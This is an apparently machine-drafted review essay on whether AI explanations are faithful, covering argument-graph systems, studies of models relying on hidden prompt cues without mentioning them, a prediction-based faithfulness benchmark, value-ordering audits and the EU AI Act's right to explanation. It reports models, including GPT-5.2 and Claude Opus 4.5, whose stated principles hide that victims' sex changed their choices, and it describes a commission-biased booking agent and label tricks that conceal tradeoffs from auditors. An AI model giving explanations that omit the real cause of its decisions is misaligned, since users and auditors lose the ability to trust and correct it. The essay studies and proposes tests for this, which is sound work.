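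For graphs in which arguments simply win or lose, they define a related property called acceptability. The arguments for the verdict should be able to defend themselves as a set when confidence is high, and unable to when it is low. The printed formula for high confidence contains a negation that reverses the condition, but their wording and examples make the intended meaning clear.

The acceptability score that Kotonya and Toni propose also needs correcting before use. An acceptable explanation of a confident verdict should score 1, but the formula divides by the number of arguments in the whole graph. A graph with one argument for the verdict, one attacker and one reply to the attacker therefore scores only 1/3. They present the framework as a position paper and report no experiments.

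### The dispute over "faithful by construction"

Freedman and colleagues claim that argumentative language models, which compute a verdict from a graph of arguments and scores that a language model supplies, are inherently faithful. They compare the graph to a decision tree, whose rules necessarily describe what the tree computes. In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, nothing forces the model's answer to follow from the steps it has written. In their ArgEval paper, Dejl and colleagues also call explanations drawn from such graphs "faithful by construction".

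This is true of the step from the graph to the verdict, because the formula always produces the same result from the same arguments and scores. But Freedman and colleagues ran the language model with a setting that makes its output vary, so a second run can produce different arguments and scores, and a different verdict. Recomputing the verdict from the saved graph tests only the step from graph to verdict, which is guaranteed by construction.

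This division of labour leads to the main objection, which is that the graph does not show why the model wrote these arguments and gave them these scores. Suppose the model scores a supporting argument at 0.6 and an attacking one at 0.7. Under DF-QuAD, a claim that starts from 0.5 ends at 0.45 and counts as false. Now suppose someone adds to the prompt that a professor believes the claim, and the scores become 0.8 and 0.5. The claim ends at 0.65 and counts as true. The explanation "the supporting argument outweighs the attacking one" accurately describes the calculation, but the professor's opinion caused the verdict and appears nowhere in the graph.

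A user also can't learn much by asking about a score, because Freedman and colleagues' prompt tells the model to judge both how well an argument supports the claim and how accurate it is, and to answer with one number. A score of 0.4 could mean that the argument is probably false, or that it is true but irrelevant. Adding more arguments doesn't solve the problem, because the outermost ones still get their scores directly from the model. This is the case in ArgLLM-App, where Dejl and colleagues limit the graphs to two levels to avoid overloading users.

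Defenders of these systems can reply that every explanation leaves something unexplained. A decision tree is a standard example of a transparent model, although its rules do not explain why the training data led to them. A graph also limits the unexplained part to a few visible items that a person can check. By checking such items, the ArgEval researchers traced the system's mistaken advice on surgery to facts the model had extracted, and they corrected the error without knowing why the model had made it.

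The reply makes a convincing case that graphs help people find and fix errors, but it does not justify telling a user that the graph shows why the system reached its verdict. The comparison with a decision tree is also weaker than it looks, because a tree applies the same rules to every case, while an argumentative language model writes a new graph after it has seen the claim. It can therefore choose arguments and scores that fit an answer it was already likely to give. ArgEval is more like a tree because it uses the same graphs for every patient. The model only extracts facts about each new patient, and a person can check those against the records.

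ArgEval's test cases would allow a direct check of this difference. The made-up patients form 180 pairs, each a man and a woman with otherwise identical details. Dejl and colleagues added sex because doctors typically see it as irrelevant to the choice of treatment. If no condition in ArgEval's graphs mentions sex, a difference within a pair must come from the extraction of facts. A system that writes a new graph for each patient could let sex affect any argument or score without mentioning it. The published measures compare the systems' scores with the correct labels, so they do not test for this difference.

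### Hidden cues in language models' reasoning

Researchers have studied the same problem in the reasoning that language models write in ordinary text. A common method is to add a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often relied on such cues without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models, which write long deliberations before answering, also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another of Turpin's results, in which models gave answers that followed a stereotype and then gave other reasons for them.

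These findings are good evidence that written reasoning can omit a cause, but the method becomes less useful as models improve. If a cue no longer sways a model, there is no influence for its reasoning to include or omit, and the test provides little evidence about the model's other decisions.

### Predicting new decisions from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next. They evaluated 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered medical diagnosis, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The test has four steps:

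1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second question from the same dataset that differs in at most two details, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
3. Five other language models predict the first model's answer to the second question, once with its explanation and once without.
4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers compare the answer with the predictions.

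The measure is (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀), where a₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and a₁ is the accuracy with it. This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the result is 0.04/0.20, or 20 per cent.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, by 11 to 37 per cent on this measure, or 4 to 11 percentage points of raw accuracy. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated that a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have scored 78 per cent. Its explanations scored 36 per cent, so the model's inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

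The average gain was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Citing a general principle like this can sound like a value-based argument while leaving out the detail that changed the decision.

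Between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations from the models listed led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues found that sex, race and age were not especially likely to be involved in the income task, where education and occupation caused more problems. They conclude that most of the unfaithfulness arose because the models had difficulty describing how they used relevant factors, and that there was little sign they were trying to hide bias.

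An explanation that improves prediction may still not describe what caused the decision. To investigate this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
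| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was more useful than another model's in every family, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But other models' explanations gave roughly 90 per cent of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a plausible reason for the answer, which a model can supply without knowing how another one decided.

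*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about self-explanation, arguing that a model produces explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about that process. The small advantage in the table is evidence against an absolute version of this claim. Some of the advantage may come from the private reasoning that some models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so a tester should record the agent's decisions with and without the request.

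The experiment has other limits. The observers were language models, so it does not measure how well people would predict. All the questions had two possible answers, and the models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone.

### Comparing graphs with free-text reasoning

Published comparisons of argumentative language models with step-by-step reasoning mostly measure accuracy. A table in Dejl and colleagues' paper on ArgEval classifies argument-based systems as giving faithful explanations and ordinary language models as not giving them. The classification is based on how the systems work, not on a measurement.

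Mayne and colleagues' method could measure whether argument graphs explain a language model's decisions better than free-text reasoning does. The same model would judge the same cases twice, once with each kind of explanation, and observers would use each explanation to predict the model's judgements on similar cases. Graphs from argumentative language models might help observers no more than free text, because a graph about one claim does not determine which arguments and scores the model will produce for the next. ArgEval should help much more, because an observer who had its general graphs and the correct facts about a new patient could compute the recommendation exactly.

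### When a justification is enough

An explanation that played no part in the decision can still be useful. Suppose a system recommends 40 gray of radiotherapy for an elderly patient and gives the explanation that older patients usually do better with the lower dose. An oncologist can check this against the clinical guidelines. If the claim is true and applies to the patient, it is a good reason for the treatment, whatever led the system to recommend it. The traveller who ranks comfort first likewise has no reason to complain if the cheapest-ticket program buys her a train ticket today.

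She can't rely on the justification for anything beyond today's ticket, such as predicting what the program will buy when the plane is cheaper. A justification can also hide discrimination. Someone who heard only GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures would have no reason to suspect that the sex of the victims mattered.

Kotonya and Toni recommend explanations that justify a verdict partly because such explanations can help a system gain its user's trust. This calls for caution because trust in the system should depend on how it decides. A justification can support accepting a single decision if the user can check its premises and knows that it may not be what caused the decision. It should count for less if the system can argue just as well for the opposite choice, which the user can test by asking the system to do so.

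### A test procedure

The tests below assume that the graph computes the decision, and the first takes the least effort. If the graph instead re-expresses or approximates another procedure, the first test is to compare the graph's results with that procedure's on every possible input, or on a large sample that includes unusual cases.

| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the decision from the saved graph | The graph accounts for the final step | Something outside the graph decided |
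| Delete the stated reason and recompute, then delete reasons in pairs | The choice changes, so the reason mattered | The choice never changes, so the reason was idle |
| Change a value or a fact, and run the whole agent several times | Decision and explanation change as the graph predicts | The explanation is incomplete, or the agent ignores the input it cites |
| Add an irrelevant cue or swap an irrelevant detail | Nothing moves beyond the usual variation between runs | An unstated factor affects the arguments or scores |
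| Ask people to predict new decisions, with and without the explanation | The explanation conveys something about how the agent decides | It is uninformative, or misleading if predictions get worse |

An argumentative language model could pass the first two tests and fail the fourth. Its explanation would then faithfully describe the calculation, but the user would still need to examine the scores before relying on the verdict.

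## Auditing value tradeoffs across many decisions

An explanation can be faithful without showing whether the agent weighs its values the same way across decisions, so an auditor needs a record of many decisions to check. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. An agent could have told each family that preventing fraud outranked sparing them an investigation, and only a comparison between families would have exposed the pattern.

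### What one decision reveals

Under Bench-Capon's rule of defeat, each failed attack shows which of two values ranks higher. If the traveller takes the train and the argument for the plane attacks the argument for the train but fails to defeat it, the auditor can record the constraint "comfort above speed".

To infer an agent's value ordering reliably from its choices, an auditor also needs to know the rejected options and the facts of each case. For example, an agent might choose the train over the plane and the coach. If all three would have arrived on time, the choice gives two constraints on the ordering, comfort above speed and comfort above economy. If the coach would have arrived late, the choice doesn't show whether the agent ranks comfort above economy, because it may have rejected the coach for being late.

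One ordering of the values can satisfy all the constraints if no chain of constraints leads from a value back to itself, and a program can check this quickly. Constraints also narrow the possible orderings. "Comfort above speed" leaves three of the six orderings of comfort, speed and economy, and adding "speed above economy" leaves one. The auditor can then predict that the traveller will choose the train over a punctual coach, and check the prediction against her next trip.

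### Three trips that form a circle

Suppose the log contains three trips on which every option would have arrived on time:

| Trip | Options | Choice | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | train, plane | train | comfort above speed |
| Conference | plane, coach | plane | speed above economy |
| Family visit | coach, train | coach | economy above comfort |

Each explanation is acceptable on its own, but no ordering satisfies all three constraints. Any two constraints are compatible, so an auditor who sampled only two trips would have judged the agent consistent and predicted its third choice wrongly.

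The agent may really be inconsistent. It might choose at random, or choose first and then cite whichever ordering fits. But an agent that follows a stable rule can also produce this log in at least three ways.

The agent's ordering of values may depend on context. It might rank comfort above speed on holidays, speed above economy when an employer pays, and economy above comfort when the traveller is short of money. Each context then needs only one comparison, which leaves three possible orderings per context and 27 combinations that fit the log. This fit is weak evidence, because an auditor who can invent a new context for every awkward decision can explain any log of this kind without being able to predict the next choice. The auditor therefore has to define the contexts without looking at the choices, and the contexts have to recur, so that the agent's choices on the next holiday can test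 the claim about holidays.

**A label is wrong.** Perhaps the agent chose the train during the holiday to travel with a friend. The constraint should then have been "company above speed". Combined with the other two constraints, this gives the ordering company, speed, economy, comfort, which contains no circle.

The amounts mattered. Suppose the agent converts everything into money instead of ranking values, counting an hour as £20 and one grade of comfort as £30.

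| Trip | In favour of the chosen option | In favour of the rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | train one grade more comfortable (£30) | plane one hour faster (£20) |
| Conference | plane five hours faster (£100) | coach £60 cheaper |
| Family visit | coach £50 cheaper | train one grade more comfortable (£30) |

The agent applied the same rates every time, and the circle appears only because the auditor discarded the amounts. An auditor who keeps them can learn from the same log that the agent values an hour at more than £12, and a grade of comfort at more than an hour but less than £50. Auditing the eldercare robot without the amounts would cause the same problem, since its principle also depends on them.

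All three accounts fit the log perfectly, so the auditor has to run the agent again to choose between them. The auditor should first repeat each trip unchanged, as in the tests of faithfulness, to rule out chance. After that, each suspected cause has its own experiment:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | the purpose of the trip or who pays, with the same options and amounts | the choice changes |
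| Wrong label | whether the friend is on the train | the agent flies, although the train is still more comfortable |
| Amounts | the time the plane saves on the holiday | the agent flies once the saving is large enough, here above an hour and a half |

An auditor who has old records but no access to the agent can only look for pairs of decisions that happen to differ in one of these respects.

### When an assignment of values can reproduce the decisions

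In *From Contexts to Values* (August 2026), Sadowski and Chudziak determine the limits of the explanation by context. They take a fixed set of arguments and attacks, a list of contexts, and a record of which attacks succeed in which context. For example, a safety argument may defeat a cost argument during an incident but not during routine planning. They ask whether someone could reproduce the whole record by giving each argument a single value that holds in every context and giving each context its own complete ranking of the values.

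They prove that this is possible exactly when the arguments can be sorted into groups, one for each value, that meet four conditions:

1. An attack between two arguments in the same group succeeds in every context, because neither argument's value outranks the other's.
2. In any one context, all attacks from one group on another have the same outcome. If one comfort argument defeats a speed argument, every comfort argument that attacks a speed argument does too.
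3. In any one context, if arguments in two groups attack each other, the attacks from exactly one side succeed.
4. In any one context, the resulting preferences between groups do not form a circle.

The ban on circles applies to each context separately. If the auditor treats the holiday, the conference and the family visit as three contexts, the traveller's log is reproducible. Two contexts would be enough, because any two of the constraints are consistent with each other. If the auditor treats all three trips as one context, the log is not reproducible.

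Their program finds the groups by starting with each argument in its own group and merging groups only when the conditions require it. It reports failure if an attack inside a group fails in some context. A simplified version of their worked example has three arguments, where X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X. In one context all three attacks succeed. If the arguments had different values, X's value would have to outrank Y's, Y's outrank Z's and Z's outrank X's, which is impossible, so all three must share one value. In another context only X's attack on Y fails, which requires Y's value to outrank X's. Each context can be reproduced by itself, but no single assignment of values works for both.

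The program handled 1,000 arguments, 100,000 attacks and 20 contexts in five seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. Its answers matched a brute-force check on all 547,795 cases with three arguments and up to three contexts. But it requires the outcome of every attack, and the question becomes harder if a log records only which arguments the agent accepted. Sadowski and Chudziak give no fast method for that problem even with a single context, and with several contexts they know of nothing better than brute force. An agent built for auditing should therefore log its attacks and their outcomes as well as its choices.

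They also measured how often a randomly generated record is reproducible:

| Arguments | 1 context | 2 contexts | 3 contexts | 4 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% | below 0.002% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.003% | below 0.002% | below 0.002% |

In this sample, each possible attack is equally likely to be absent or to have any particular pattern of success and failure across the contexts. Sadowski and Chudziak call it "a null model, not a model of applications". An agent that ranks values passes by construction, so the percentages don't estimate how many real agents would pass. They do show that the conditions are demanding enough that a large log from a real agent is unlikely to meet them by chance.

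Some of the rarity comes from requiring a complete ranking of values in every context, which Bench-Capon's rule does not need. Suppose the agent has no preference between comfort and speed on holidays but prefers comfort at conferences. On holidays, Train and Plane defeat each other, so by the third condition they must share a value. At conferences, Plane's attack on Train fails, so they must have different values. The test therefore rejects this ordinary agent. If contexts may leave some values unranked, the agent passes, and so does the example of X, Y and Z. For two arguments and two contexts, a hand count gives 14 reproducible records out of 25 with complete rankings and 18 when incomplete ones are allowed. These calculations, which are not in the paper, suggest that an auditor should allow for indifference before concluding that an agent does not follow values.

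### How an audit can misdescribe an agent

Suppose a booking agent earns commission from one train company, and its comfort argument defeats the plane's speed only for that company's trains. An auditor who looks for the ordering of values that best fits the agent's decisions might report that it puts comfort above speed in 80 per cent of cases, and treat the exceptions as noise. But the exceptions all involve other companies' trains, which shows that the agent's ranking of comfort and speed depends on the train company.

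This agent would also pass the reproducibility test if the auditor let the program choose the groups. The program would put the two comfort arguments in separate groups and rank one above speed and the other below. It returns groups without names, and where nothing forces a merge, each "value" is a single argument. The auditor should therefore start from the labels the agent cites and check whether those meet the four conditions. The booking agent fails the second condition because two arguments it labels "comfort" have different outcomes against speed in the same context.

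Even labels that pass may not be the agent's reasons. If a regulation stops safety objections from counting outside incidents, an ordering that ranks safety below cost in routine planning will match every outcome. But it would be wrong to report that the agent cares less about safety during routine planning, because the regulation accounts for those outcomes.

### Decisions that hold under every ordering

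An audit should separate decisions that hold under every ordering of the values, which Bench-Capon would call objectively acceptable, from those that depend on the ordering. The direct method is to recompute each decision under every ordering and note whether an argument is accepted under all, some or none of them. Sadowski and Chudziak classify arguments across contexts in the same way. With five values, there are only 120 orderings to try.

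An example from Prajescu and Confalonieri suits this check. Chris asks his bank to refund a payment he says he never authorised. The bank replies that the payment was properly authenticated and that he was careless with his credentials.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Chris deserves a full refund | customer protection | B1 |
| C2 | The bank failed to protect his account | customer protection | B1 |
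| C3 | The bank's security was too weak | security | B1 |
| C4 | The bank missed that the payment was suspicious | security | B3 |
| C5 | Someone hacked his account | customer protection | B4 |
| B1 | The bank does not owe a full refund | fairness | C1 |
| B2 | The bank warned him repeatedly about phishing | compliance with the law | C2 |
| B3 | The payment was correctly authenticated | fairness | C1 |
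| B4 | Chris shared his credentials negligently | due diligence | C1, C5 |

They suppose that the court ranks customer protection first, then compliance with the law, fairness, security and due diligence, and conclude that Chris wins with arguments C1, C2 and C5. Recomputing the example confirms that he wins, but under Bench-Capon's rule the grounded extension also contains C3, C4, B2 and B3, since no attack on any of them succeeds. An explanation to the bank should therefore concede that it authenticated the payment correctly and warned the customer, and say that neither point outweighs customer protection.

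Running all 120 orderings, which the paper does not do, gives this result:

| Outcome | Orderings |
|---|---|
| The refund claim C1 is accepted | 45 |
| The bank's claim B1 is accepted | 42 |
| Neither is accepted | 33 |

C3, C4 and B2 are accepted under every ordering because nothing attacks them. The refund stands exactly when two conditions hold. Customer protection must rank above due diligence, and fairness must not rank above both customer protection and security. The rank of compliance with the law does not affect the refund.

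That condition is more useful to report than "45 out of 120". The count would be a probability only if every ordering were equally likely, and nobody has reason to think courts choose rankings at random. A judge can compare the condition with her own priorities and see whether she would have decided the same way.

### How labels can flatter a tradeoff

Prajescu and Confalonieri suggest that the bank could probably win only by proving gross negligence or fraud. But the bank could at least stop Chris from winning by changing the value assigned to B4. Its lawyers could argue that refunding careless customers encourages fraud against everyone else, so B4 promotes customer protection. B4 and C5 would then share a value and defeat each other, and B4's attack on the refund claim would also succeed. The grounded extension would contain none of B4, C5 and C1, so Chris's claim to a refund would no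 longer be established, even though the facts, the attacks and the court's ranking of values had not changed.

The relabelled dispute also looks better in an audit. The log would show two considerations of customer protection in conflict, rather than the customer's carelessness against his protection. A company could do this systematically by labelling its savings "fairness" or "sustainability". An auditor who counted how often the company put cost ahead of the customer's interests would then find no cases.

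Merging two values hides the conflicts between them in a similar way, because attacks between arguments that share a value succeed under every ordering. Splitting a value can rescue an argument that no ordering could save. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Choosing the Lens*, give an example with four arguments from three perspectives. In a review of a software change, the perspectives could be performance, reliability and finance:

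- The proposal is a performance argument.
- A performance objection attacks the proposal.
- A reliability objection attacks both the proposal and the performance objection, which attacks it back.
- A finance argument attacks the reliability objection.

As long as all three perspectives count, no ranking of them gets the proposal accepted. The performance objection always defeats the proposal because the two share a perspective. Only the reliability objection could defeat the performance objection, and any ranking that lets it do so also lets it defeat the proposal.

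The proposal's sponsor can get around this by having performance excluded from the review, even though the proposal itself came from the performance perspective. The proposal remains under consideration, but the performance objection no longer counts. If finance ranks above reliability, the finance argument then defeats the remaining objection and the proposal is accepted.

Relabelling the arguments' values has much the same effect without leaving out anyone's argument. If the four arguments have four different values, ranked from highest to lowest in the order proposal, finance argument, performance objection, reliability objection, Bench-Capon's rule accepts the proposal. Someone who saw only the final graph would find a valid argument under a stated ordering.

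An auditor can make this harder by having people assign the labels before the decision, without knowing which outcome each label would favour. The log should also record which perspectives counted and who chose them. For decisions already made, the auditor can repeat the calculation with each label a reasonable person might have chosen. There will often be several, as when the students read the insulin case differently. If a reasonable change of label reverses a decision, the auditor should report this alongside the result for different orderings.

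### What the law asks for

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces it, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if four conditions hold:

- An organisation took a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system.
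- The system is among those listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, essential services and the administration of justice. Systems under point 2 of the list, on critical infrastructure, are exempt.
- The decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system has to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

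Under the text of the Act, this right, set out in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027, but the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the 2026 date. The amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but they do not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

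It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. An organisation could therefore infer from the text that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. A claimant could infer that Article 86 does apply, because Annex III already lists the systems and the legislators chose not to postpone the article.

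For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed sections take effect, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring such systems into line. Read literally, this could leave someone without a claim under Article 86, even after 2027, if a bank's old, unchanged system refuses her a loan. She may still be able to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved, human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

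Article 86 does not mention values. "Customer protection outranked due diligence" might well be a main element of a decision, but the article doesn't require an organisation to disclose how it ranks values, which objections failed, or any test of whether the explanation is faithful. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For a value-based decision, that would mean at least naming the argument that lost and the ranking that defeated it, so that the person affected could dispute either.

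The right also belongs to one person and concerns one decision. Three customers could each receive a clear explanation without any of them seeing that the three decisions form a circle. The 2026 amendments come closer to what an audit needs. They let the EU's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to provide access to those systems, explain them, and keep the relevant data and documents. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. But the Office could not run most of the checks described here if the saved records lacked the rejected options or the reasons for the labels.

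Prajescu and Confalonieri compare explanations based on past cases, on rules, on a mixture of the two, and on arguments. They conclude that arguments suit the law best because people can contest them. An argument graph does give a claimant specific points to attack, but explanations based on cases or rules can also be challenged, contrary to their claim. Lawyers challenge precedents by pointing out relevant differences, and they challenge the application of a rule by denying that its conditions hold.

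The paper supports its conclusion only with invented disputes, and it calls for studies with legal professionals and the public. In the bank dispute, its list of accepted arguments omits two points that the bank had won. A reader could find the omission only because the paper includes every argument, value and attack.
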